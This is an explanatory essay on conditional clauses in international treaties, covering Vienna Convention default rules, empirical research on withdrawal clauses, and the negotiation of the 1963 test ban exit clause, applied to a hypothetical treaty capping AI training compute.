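# Conditional clauses in international treaties and their use in agreements on AI

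## What conditional clauses are and what treaty law says without them

A conditional clause in a treaty makes some effect of the treaty depend on an event, a date or a decision. These clauses set when the treaty becomes binding, when a state may leave it or stop performing it, when the parties must reopen its terms, and which activities it does not cover. Arms limitation treaties have contained them since at least the naval agreements of the 1920s, and draft treaties to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also contain them.

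Suppose two rival states are considering a compute cap, an upper limit on the computation that either may use to train an AI system. Before signing, each government will want to know what happens if the other cheats, if a country outside the treaty catches up, or if the danger that led to the cap passes. The negotiators can answer these questions in the treaty. Where they do not, general treaty law applies, mostly through the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Under its rules, leaving a treaty is difficult and reacting to such events is slow.

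### From signature to the end of a treaty

Negotiating states adopt the text of a treaty and then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry it out. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention imposes a lighter duty on signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until they make clear that they will not join. A government that signed a compute cap and then rushed to complete an enormous training run before ratifying would have difficulty justifying the run under Article 18.

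Ratification is the formal act, after signature, by which a state consents to be bound. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Convention, warned in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) against confusing this act with the parliamentary approval that many constitutions require first. Internationally, ratification usually takes effect when the state hands its instrument of ratification to the depositary, the state or body that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications and notices.

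A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. A state is a party only once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty may set the date and conditions for its own entry into force. If it does not, and the negotiators agree on nothing else, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so a single holdout can block it. The Vienna Convention itself was to enter into force thirty days after the 35th ratification or accession (accession is joining without having signed). It opened for signature on 23 May 1969. The United Kingdom deposited its ratification on 25 June 1971 but was not bound until the Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than eight years later.

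Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is one party's lawful departure from a treaty, while termination ends the treaty for all its parties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that when a treaty has only two parties, either one's withdrawal terminates it. A larger treaty generally continues among the remaining parties. In a suspension, a state temporarily stops performing a treaty but remains a party. Under Article 72, that state must avoid acts that would obstruct a return to performance.

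### Five families of clause

Negotiators have many devices for adjusting a commitment. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* sorts them by when in the treaty's life they operate and by whether one state can use them alone. The table compares five families of clauses more closely, by what triggers them, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what they change. It also gives the Vienna Convention's rule for a treaty that lacks each kind of clause.

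| Family | Typical trigger | Who usually decides | What changes | Rule if the clause is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | A threat to a party's security, or its wish to leave | The departing party | Its membership ends | All parties must consent, unless the treaty implies a right to leave (Articles 54 and 56) |
| Suspension | A breach, an emergency or an outsider's conduct | One party, all parties or a treaty body | Performance stops for a time | Consent, or a material breach by another party (Articles 57, 58 and 60) |
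| Entry threshold | Ratification by a given number, list or weight of states | The depositary, by counting | The treaty begins to bind | Every negotiating state must consent (Article 24) |
| Renegotiation | A date, or a change in technology or relative strength | The parties, usually together | The terms or the duration | Amendment by agreement, binding only those that accept it (Articles 39 and 40) |
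| Carve-out | The kind of activity, actor or purpose | Often the party that relies on it | The reach of the duty, from the first day | The duty covers whatever its wording covers |

The effect of a conditional clause depends heavily on who decides whether its condition is met. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Lawyers call this a self-judging clause because the state invoking it makes that decision. If a clause with the same trigger required a joint decision, any other party could block the departure.

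Two clauses with the same trigger can have different effects. Cheating by a rival may justify a state in leaving the treaty for good or in suspending its obligations until the rival complies, but only suspension keeps the treaty's inspections and meetings in place for that state. Some clauses combine features of two families. An escalator clause, for example, lets parties exceed a limit by a stated procedure when another state exceeds it. It has the same trigger as a suspension clause, but it changes the treaty's terms while the treaty stays in force.

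### The default rules on breach, consent and release

Treaty law's default rule is clearest for cheating. Under Article 60, a material breach of a treaty between two states entitles the injured state to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Training a system far above the cap would surely be a material breach, but submitting a report late might not be.

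An injured state has less freedom when a treaty has more than two parties. The other parties can end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator may suspend its own performance if the treaty is the kind in which one state's material breach radically changes every party's position. A cap that each government accepts only because its rivals do seems to be that kind of treaty, but a state relying on this rule would have to argue that it is.

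It would also have to follow Article 65. A state that invokes one of the Convention's grounds for leaving or suspending a treaty must notify the other parties of the step it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can ask for a conciliation commission. The commission has twelve months from its formation to report, and its report is not binding. A rival could finish a large training run long before such a dispute ended.

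This weakness was deliberate, or at least known to the drafters. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to send these disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Others thought that unrealistic because recent conventions had not provided for compulsory jurisdiction. The Commission settled for notice and negotiation as the most that governments would accept. So for the ordinary grounds of exit and suspension, the default law defines the trigger with some care but gives no judge automatic authority to decide whether it has occurred.

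If the danger passes, Articles 54 and 57 let the parties end or suspend the treaty at any time, provided that they all consent and first consult states which have ratified but are not yet bound. The Commission favoured unanimity because termination takes away every party's rights. One party that still sees a danger, or wants its neighbours restrained, can therefore keep the rest bound by the cap. Article 58 allows two or more parties to suspend provisions between themselves alone, but only if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties' rights and duties are unaffected, and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Normally they must also notify the others. Two leading AI powers in a wider treaty would struggle to meet those conditions, since every other party would be affected by whatever they trained during the suspension.

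Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty continues even if withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. One exception is the 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which ends if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. Negotiators who think a compute cap is pointless without a particular country should state in the treaty that the cap depends on that country's participation.

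Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but rights, duties and legal situations that arose from performance before that date remain. Helfer points out that the state also stays responsible for violations committed before or during its notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and being released. Article 43 preserves duties that bind it under other international law. None of these rules would keep the departing state bound by the compute cap. For that, the negotiators need a survival clause, which keeps some duties in force after withdrawal.

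### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that may leave must still give at least twelve months' notice, a period the International Law Commission chose to protect the remaining parties.

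The two exceptions come from a dispute, which Helfer reconstructs, between two British jurists who reported to the Commission in turn. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no provision on exit should last indefinitely and end only by mutual agreement. He made exceptions where the terms pointed to a right of exit, or where the treaty belonged to a class that by its nature permits one, such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock rejected this general presumption and considered each type of treaty separately. He thought states could leave treaties of trade, alliance, technical cooperation and arbitration, as well as the founding treaties of international organisations. The treaties he thought continue indefinitely included those that fix boundaries, those that codify general international law, and treaties of peace and disarmament.

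Waldock and Fitzmaurice were closer than this suggests. Waldock presumed against withdrawal from treaties on neither of his lists, unless they were clearly meant to be temporary. Their approaches lead to the same result for disarmament treaties, because Fitzmaurice did not name these among his exceptions. Neither scheme became law as written. The Commission's 1966 draft dropped the lists and made the right to withdraw depend on what the parties had intended, with the character of the treaty as one piece of evidence. The Vienna conference then adopted a British amendment that restored the nature of the treaty as a separate ground.

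The Commission had reason to distrust general categories. At the 1958 Geneva conference on the law of the sea, delegates voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, against adding an exit clause to the conventions that codified existing law. Some opponents thought a right to leave was inconsistent with codification, while some delegates believed that states had this right even without a clause. When Senegal denounced two of the Geneva conventions in 1971, the United Kingdom replied that no state could denounce them unilaterally.

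North Korea provided the best-known test of Article 56. It had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 14 September 1981, according to the University of Minnesota's *Ratification of International Human Rights Treaties*. On 21 August 1997 a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities adopted a resolution criticising its human rights record. Two days later the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, wrote to the Secretary-General that his government had decided to withdraw. He called the decision self-defence and said no international rule on withdrawal could restrict it.

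The covenant has no exit clause. The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) reproduces North Korea's letter and the legal memorandum the UN Secretariat sent in reply. North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and the Convention does not apply retroactively to a covenant of 1966, so the Secretariat applied Article 56 as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. (Helfer calls the article's customary status an open question.) The Secretariat inferred that the negotiators had left out an exit clause intentionally, because related texts allowed withdrawal. States could withdraw their acceptance of the covenant's own optional complaints procedure, and there were exit clauses in the protocol negotiated alongside the covenant, the 1965 convention on racial discrimination and the European Convention on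 Human Rights.

On the nature of the treaty, the Secretariat used Waldock's list of treaties that no party may denounce, and placed the covenant among those that codify or develop general international law. It added that human rights treaties express universal values from which states should not retreat. It also found that the resolution was not a fundamental change of circumstances, since the sub-commission that passed it was not an organ of the covenant. North Korea could therefore withdraw only under Article 54, which required every other party to agree, and Denmark formally refused.

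The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reached the same conclusion because the rights belong to the people living in a country and survive a change of government. North Korea confirmed its position in November 1997, but it submitted an overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and took part when the Committee examined the report in 2001. Helfer cites the view that North Korea appears to have accepted that it could not leave the covenant.

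For a treaty on AI, the precedent points mostly against an implied right to withdraw. Exit clauses are common in arms control, so leaving one out of a compute cap would suggest that the omission was deliberate, as the Secretariat inferred when it compared the covenant with related treaties. Waldock's list also explicitly includes disarmament. A state that wanted to leave could answer that the cap was a stopgap, and quote Sir Francis Vallat, who introduced the British amendment at Vienna and said that it would apply to treaties "intrinsically temporary in character". The argument from universal rights would not help states that wanted to hold it to the treaty. The practical consequences would also be harder to accept than in 1997. Other governments could go on respecting their own citizens' rights whatever North Korea did, but a state whose rival had stopped observing a compute cap could not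 wait three years for it to resume reporting. North Korea's later departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does have an exit clause, raised different questions.

### Why changed circumstances rarely release a state

Article 62 seems the natural provision for a party to invoke when an outsider is overtaking it. It codifies an old doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), under which a treaty may stop binding its parties when the conditions behind it change. The International Law Commission thought the law needed such a way out but feared that states would abuse it, because circumstances always change and a state can easily claim that the change matters. It therefore worded the rule negatively, so that a state may not invoke a change of circumstances unless all five conditions are met.

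- The change concerns circumstances that existed when the states concluded the treaty.
- It is fundamental.
- The parties did not foresee it.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

Even then, a state may not invoke the rule if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. Under Article 45, it can lose the right to invoke the rule if it carries on with the treaty after learning the facts. The Article 65 procedure applies here as well, which requires notice and a waiting period and allows other parties to object.

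The International Law Commission found that, before 1966, national courts had often recognized the doctrine of changed circumstances but had rejected its application in every case before them. In the Free Zones case of 1932, France argued that changed circumstances had ended Swiss customs privileges dating from 1815 and 1816. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Switzerland that the circumstances that had changed were not the ones on which the parties had relied, and that France had waited too long to object. A new government's change of policy would not normally be grounds for ending a treaty either, though some members of the Commission would not rule it out for a treaty of alliance.

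The outsider's progress in AI may well meet two of the five conditions, since it may be a fundamental change and the parties may have agreed to the cap only because they were ahead. But they foresaw it. Two governments that discuss before signing what to do if a third country catches up will have trouble claiming later that nobody expected this, and their negotiating records could prove the opposite. The last condition is also hard to meet, because a competitor's success makes the cap more dangerous to observe but doesn't change the duty to stay below the same amount of computation.

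States can deal with a foreseen event by writing a clause for it into the treaty. The Commission noted that Article 62 would seldom matter for treaties of limited duration or those that a party can end by giving notice, because a state that can leave can press the others to revise the terms. It also pointed to the naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1936, which contained changed-circumstances clauses even though they were meant to last only for limited periods. Their drafters could name the change that mattered and settle in advance what a party could do about it.

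## Why states accept conditional clauses, and what the data show

A clause that releases one government from a treaty when its circumstances change will also release its rivals when theirs do. Governments routinely accept this risk, and the typical agreement registered with the United Nations has a withdrawal clause. Lawyers and political scientists explain the choice as a trade-off in which the right to leave protects a state against bad surprises, making it more willing to join, but also allows it to leave simply because it would gain by doing so.

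### Insurance and opportunism

Governments negotiate treaties under uncertainty. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) argues that a withdrawal clause gives them an easy way out if a treaty turns out badly, so, other things being equal, more states should ratify a treaty that has one. They may also accept deeper or broader commitments than they would otherwise risk. Taken alone, these advantages favour a generous clause that any party can use.

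A state can also use the clause when it has suffered no bad surprise. A government might benefit from its partners' restraint for several years, then see an advantage in ending its own. As Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans point out in *Insuring the weak*, if it withdraws under the clause instead of breaking the treaty, the others have no breach to respond to.

The threat of leaving can also give a state leverage. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. It used the loss of its money and support to press both bodies to change, and later rejoined them. At the end of the talks that created the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits. They then ratified the new agreement as a single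 package, so developing countries had to accept all of it. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, adds that some states threaten to leave an organisation because they want it to return to its original purpose, which is hard to call opportunism.

The surprise a state fears may come from its own partners. Daßler and his co-authors model an organisation in which a core of powerful members can outvote the weak. After everyone has joined, the core can adopt a programme that gives it a benefit *x* and imposes an equal loss on the weak members. Weak members who cannot leave have to bear whatever the core adopts, but if they can leave without penalty, they will do so once *x* exceeds what they gain from membership, so the core keeps *x* below that level. The theory implies that exit clauses should be more common where members can be outvoted. Among organisations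 founded between 1945 and 2014, they were more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. Before the European Union's eastward enlargement, for instance, the states about to join asked for a right to leave as protection against later changes of policy.

In this model, the exit clause works even though nobody uses it or threatens to. Daßler and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect. The warning applies to every study that measures the effect of exit clauses by counting departures.

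### What leaving should cost

If states can leave a commitment without penalty, they will do so for convenience, but if the penalty is too heavy, the option to leave stops working as insurance. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed this argument for trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). They studied the escape clause, which lets a government suspend a particular commitment, for example when imports are hurting an industry. They concluded that governments should face some penalty for using the clause, because otherwise they would claim an emergency whenever an industry asked for protection.

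A small example shows how large the penalty for leaving a treaty should be. A state is deciding whether to join a treaty, such as one that caps compute. In normal times, the state gains 10 from staying in the treaty and 15 minus an exit penalty, *c*, from leaving, in whatever units it measures its interests. With probability 0.1 there is a shock, such as a country outside the treaty overtaking every member. The state then loses 120 if it stays but only *c* if it leaves.

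If the treaty has no exit and the state would keep its word even in a shock, joining is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3 on average, so the state stays out. If it can leave when the shock comes, at a loss of *c*, joining is worth 9 − 0.1*c* on average, which is positive as long as *c* is below 90. But the state must also prefer to stay in normal times, when it gets 10 by staying and 15 − *c* by leaving, so *c* must be above 5.

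| Exit price | Normal times | Shock | Average value of joining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | Stays, gains 10 | Stays, loses 120 | −3 | Does not join |
| 2 | Leaves, gains 13 | Leaves, loses 2 | 11.5 | Joins, then leaves for gain |
| 20 | Stays, gains 10 | Leaves, loses 20 | 7 | Joins, leaves only in a shock |
| 60 | Stays, gains 10 | Leaves, loses 60 | 3 | Joins, leaves only in a shock |
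| 100 | Stays, gains 10 | Leaves, loses 100 | −1 | Does not join |

The state can collect the 11.5 in the second row only while the others remain in the treaty. If they face the same payoffs, they will all leave, and there will be no restraint to exploit. Between 5 and 90, a lower price is better for the state. It pays the price in one case out of ten, so each extra 10 reduces the value of joining by 1. Negotiators who knew these payoffs exactly would set the price just above 5. But they have to guess how tempting departure will become, which is a reason to set the price higher.

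In general, the exit price must exceed *T* − *S* and remain below *S*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *S* is the payoff from staying in normal times, *T* is the payoff from leaving before the state pays the exit price, and *p* is the probability of a shock. Such a price exists only if *T* is smaller than *S*/*p*, which is 100 in the example. If *T* were 110 instead of 15, only a price above 100 would deter opportunists, and at that price the state would not join. A compute cap could have this problem if the first country to leave gained a lasting lead. More frequent shocks also narrow the range of workable prices. If the shock came two times in three, both limits would be 5 and no price would work.

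In the example, the penalty for leaving is the same in both situations because the other parties are assumed to be unable to tell them apart. If they can check whether a shock has happened, the treaty can set a low penalty for leaving after a shock and a high one at any other time. A self-judging clause loses this advantage unless a false claim has consequences of its own.

The first row of the table also depends on the assumption that states without a right to leave will stay, and some have not. Helfer lists states that quit organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the same period, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. All returned within a few years. They accepted the organisations' description of their absence as a pause in participation,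 and often paid part of the dues they had missed. Even without an exit clause, a state can leave if it is willing to bear the losses from a breach. In the example, a state that expected those losses to be below 90 would join without an exit clause.

### What negotiators write

The best general picture of treaty design comes from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that the typical agreement has a withdrawal clause, no escape clause and a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements have a finite duration, compared with more than 80 percent of the economic ones. In most agreements,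 negotiators therefore chose to depart from the Vienna Convention's default.

States also choose different kinds of flexibility for different subjects. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify a provision for itself. In the sample, 32 percent of human rights agreements had reservations attached when they entered into force, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements. Economic negotiators seem to prefer an end date, which also gives the parties an occasion to renegotiate.

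Koremenos explains such differences by the problem the states are trying to solve. Some agreements, such as those on technical standards, require hard bargaining over which standard to adopt, but once the states have chosen one, none gains by deviating. In others, each state does best if the rest comply and it does not. She calls this an enforcement problem, and a compute cap between rivals would have a severe one. States that are unsure whether cooperation will benefit them in future may also refuse to cooperate unless they can renegotiate, invoke an escape clause or withdraw.

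Helfer considers exit clauses too varied to be boilerplate. He identified six types from drafting guides published by the United Nations and other international bodies. The first four let a party leave at any time, only after the first few years, only at fixed intervals, or only on a single occasion. Under the fifth, a state leaves the old treaty automatically when it ratifies a newer one. The sixth type is a treaty with no exit provision. The most common clause requires advance notice, and sometimes also requires that the treaty has been in force for a set number of years. Most clauses do not require a state to give reasons for leaving, but those in arms control treaties are the main exception.

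Researchers have studied notice periods more closely than any other feature. In an environmental or security treaty, a long notice period gives the other parties time to react and prevents a state from profiting by leaving suddenly. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, tested this idea on 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found longer notice periods where there was an enforcement problem. In her later book, Koremenos distinguished the notice period from the waiting period, an initial period during which no party may give notice. According to Helfer's summary, longer waiting periods tend to accompany commitment problems, in which a government has reason to doubt that it or its successors will keep to the policy.

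*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) recorded the notice periods in 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014.

| Notice period | Share of the 619 treaties |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | Just over a quarter |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34 percent |
| More than 12 months | About 2 percent |
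| None stated | About 36 percent |

This distribution fits the theory poorly. The theory implies that environmental treaties should have long notice periods, because states can easily free-ride on others' efforts, yet almost none exceed the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. Koremenos and Nau compared agreements with one another, so their result can hold even if the longest notice periods in their sample were modest. But it doesn't show that existing notice periods are long enough for the problem, which matters to anyone copying one into an AI treaty.

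Some of the pattern may come from habit. In *Design in Context* (2014), Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalysed the evidence on treaty design and found that earlier agreements between the same states also shape the terms of a new one. Explaining each clause only by the problem it addresses misses this influence. Peacock and colleagues found a similar effect on the decision to sign. A state that had signed four treaties with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another such treaty as a state that had signed only one. They suggest that the same officials advise on treaty after treaty and come to prefer wording they know. Where this happens, a clause's frequent use is better evidence that governments will accept it than that it works.

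### Whether exit clauses bring states in

If the insurance argument is right, easier exits should attract more states. Peacock and her co-authors tested how notice periods affect whether states sign, using a statistical model of the whole network of states and environmental treaties from 2004 to 2014. The model accounts for how each state's decision to sign depends on what others have done. It also controls for the treaty's subject, its popularity, its obligations and several characteristics of the state.

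Compared with treaties that required exactly twelve months' notice of withdrawal, those requiring more had over ten times the odds of being signed, those without a notice period had a little over half the odds, and those with a shorter period had about one-sixth. States therefore seem to value some right to leave, but to avoid treaties that their partners could leave quickly. A separate measure, scored from zero to three, counted flexibility inside the treaty, such as permission to make reservations or use exceptions. Each additional point roughly doubled the odds of signature.

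The result for long notice is fragile. Only about 2 percent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, require more than twelve months' notice. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on data from 1994 to 2004, these treaties were significantly *less* likely to attract signatures. They conclude that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, a handful of unusual ones could also produce both results.

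The data also have a selection problem, because negotiators choose the notice period with the likely members in mind. If many governments take a danger seriously, they may both demand long notice and sign in large numbers, without the long notice causing them to sign. The researchers partly addressed this by looking separately at states that joined after a treaty had entered into force, and the results held. But their data cannot include treaties that failed because the negotiators could not agree on an exit. The insurance argument is about such cases, as in the numerical example, where a state values a treaty without an exit at −3 and stays out.

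### What departures cost the state that leaves

The most detailed evidence on what states lose by leaving a treaty comes from *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023). The political scientist Averell Schmidt asked whether a state that withdraws from a treaty finds it harder to cooperate afterwards. He collected the records of all 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN series with at least one ratification between 1945 and 2010, whereas Koremenos had sampled 234 agreements. States had deposited 74,255 ratifications and made 572 unilateral exits, fewer than one for every hundred ratifications. An exit is unilateral when one state leaves while others remain bound.

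Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, since one departure makes others more likely. For each case, he counted other states' yearly ratifications of treaties that the departing state already belonged to. He then compared how this count changed after the departure was announced, both for members of the abandoned treaty and for similar states that were not members. The estimated effect of the departure is the change among members minus the change among non-members. In his simplified illustration, the members' average falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the non-members' average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5, so the estimated effect is a loss of 0.5 ratifications.

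In the real data, the remaining members of a treaty ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with a state that had left it, over seven years, than they otherwise would have. The loss was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent after four. The 25 or so members of an average treaty would normally make 368 such ratifications in seven years, but they make about 339 after a departure.

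Non-members did not reduce their cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that withdrawal gives a state a general reputation for unreliability, because non-members can also see that it has left. Schmidt argues that the remaining members react because they experience the broken commitment themselves and have to defend the treaty in public. Their reaction also qualifies the claim, common in the literature on exit clauses, that a lawful departure spares a state's reputation. The timing of the departure failed to match the treaty's withdrawal clause in only two of the 222 cases, so former partners were nearly always reacting to exits that followed the rules.

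How much an exit damages cooperation depends on the treaty and on who leaves. Exits from economic and security treaties directly harm the remaining members, and the damage spread to cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights or environmental treaties mostly hurt cooperation within those fields. The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members and when the state was leaving an international organisation.

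France's 1966 departure from the agreement on the status of NATO forces shows how this can work. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms to punish France. NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France from that year on. Their cooperation had recovered by 1972, two years after Charles de Gaulle's death. In the full sample, though, cooperation was still below its earlier level ten years after an exit.

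The data limit how far these figures can be relied on. A state's exit may result from worsening relations with the other members rather than cause them. Schmidt checked for this by rerunning the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. He found no significant drop in cooperation in the main analysis, but he did find one when he looked at how exits from environmental and human rights treaties affected economic and security cooperation. He matched members with non-members on trade, power, democracy and past cooperation, but could not measure how important the treaty was to each of them. The records also omit states that stopped complying without formally leaving, and include exits from treaties that hardly anyone cared about. Schmidt expects both to make the measured effect smaller.

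The data are also biased because states choose whether to leave. A government that expects severe retaliation has good reason to stay, and if it does, its case never enters the data. The 222 exits therefore come disproportionately from states that thought the penalty worth accepting, and the average may understate what a deterred state would have faced. Only nine of those exits were from security treaties, too few for a separate estimate. A count of ratifications also cannot be compared with the gain from leaving, so the study shows that exit carries a penalty but not whether it was above the lower limit in the numerical example.

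### What departures do to those who remain

A treaty may survive a member's withdrawal or begin to collapse because of it. In a study of international organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not lead to an organisation's death, though the departure of a founding member can hasten it. An organisation seems more likely to survive when the departing state is economically powerful, often because the remaining members reform it or the state returns. This may partly reflect selection, since powerful states may belong to organisations that were already robust. Members also have more reason to repair an organisation that a large economy might rejoin.

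These results do not transfer easily to a treaty of mutual restraint. An organisation that collects statistics or lends money can continue its work with fewer members. If a party left a compute cap, the remaining parties would be restricting themselves while their former partner was not, and the treaty's formal survival would be little evidence that they could keep doing so.

Public opinion appears fairly stable when a leading state withdraws from an agreement. Arias reports in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow* that global public support for cooperation remains largely intact after the United States disengages, and that a withdrawal announcement mainly influences the leader's own supporters. She considers cascades of withdrawal unlikely. Governments can still follow one another out of a treaty for reasons unrelated to public opinion, which is why Schmidt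 set aside later exits from the same treaty.

Schmidt's records end in 2010, so they miss the recent American departures. An opinion article in The Nation (February 2026) criticised withdrawals from an Asian agreement against piracy and from international bodies that publish market data on lead, zinc and cotton. Schmidt found that exits by major powers do more damage, so the damage from these withdrawals could be larger than his average, but seven years of ratification records for them will not exist until the early 2030s.

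## Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Arms control treaties usually set a condition for withdrawal, which negotiators have copied from one treaty to the next since 1963 with small changes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that year, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Its drafters disagreed about how much this condition should restrain the parties.

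### How negotiators settled the wording

Averell Harriman negotiated the treaty in Moscow for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union. Gromyko opposed a withdrawal clause. He argued that a sovereign state could always leave and that saying so in the treaty would make a bad impression on the public. Harriman said that US Senate approval, which requires a two-thirds vote, might be impossible without a clause, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Hailsham said that the British Parliament could accept a treaty without one but would object to secret understandings about withdrawal.

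Gromyko then appeared to accept a withdrawal clause if the Americans gave up another clause, on peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. But his draft allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances", which Washington found far too loose. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records that George Ball, a senior department official, doubted that the Senate would approve it. He said senators would think the treaty illusory if a party could denounce it for reasons unconnected with testing. He added that the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms.

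On 19 July Harriman proposed allowing withdrawal after a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, which other parties could verify. He also wanted a time limit, so that no party could cite an explosion in the distant past as grounds for leaving. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Gromyko refused, objecting to any wording that pointed to a possible violator. Hailsham asked whether he would object to any reference to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko replied. He said that broader language would cover explosions anyway and that everyone would understand what it meant.

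Washington told Harriman to hold firm. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the U.S. State Department said that every state has the power to leave a treaty if its supreme interests are in danger, but has the right to leave only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. On this view, a withdrawal clause strengthens a treaty because a state that leaves under it does not violate the treaty.

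The two sides settled the matter on 22 July. By then the Soviet draft tied the extraordinary circumstances to the treaty's contents. Harriman suggested keeping the Russian text and changing only its English translation, from "contents" to "subject matter" and from "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The English and Russian texts are equally authentic. The Americans got a link to the treaty's subject but gave up the trigger that others could check.

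### What each part of the clause does

The finished clause is Article IV of the treaty, which the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* reproduces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, repeats this wording and adds two duties.

| Element | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign right | "in exercising its national sovereignty" | Restricts nothing; it acknowledges the Soviet view that states may always leave |
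| Decision | "if it decides" | Gives the judgement to the departing party |
| Cause | "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" | Narrows the reasons a party can honestly give |
| Harm | "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" | Sets a high standard and refers to harm that has already occurred |
| Notice | Three months, to all other parties | Constrains: others can count the days, and the party's duties continue |
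| Statement of events (NPT) | The events the party "regards as" having jeopardised its interests | Requires an explanation, which others can dispute |
| Notice to the Security Council (NPT) | Three months | Gives the Council an occasion to respond, but no veto |

Only the duties to give notice and to explain leave a record that outsiders can check without accepting the departing government's view of its own interests. Even the notice period was deliberately short. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), Harriman had first suggested nine months but was willing to change it, and one participant in a Washington meeting on 21 July preferred a shorter period.

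*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces the vagueness to the drafters' intentions. During the test ban talks, the negotiators had discussed three grounds for withdrawal: a violation by a party, a dangerous test by a state outside the treaty, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. They had China in mind as the outside state, but the Soviet Union did not want to name it. The phrase "related to the subject matter" covered China without naming it. The phrase therefore dealt with the problem of an outsider catching up, for which the general law on changed circumstances offers little help.

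The same vagueness in the NPT also reassured West Germany and Italy, which feared that NATO might dissolve and leave them without nuclear protection. Because each party would judge events for itself, they could assume that they would be free to withdraw if that happened. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of wars as possible grounds for withdrawal.

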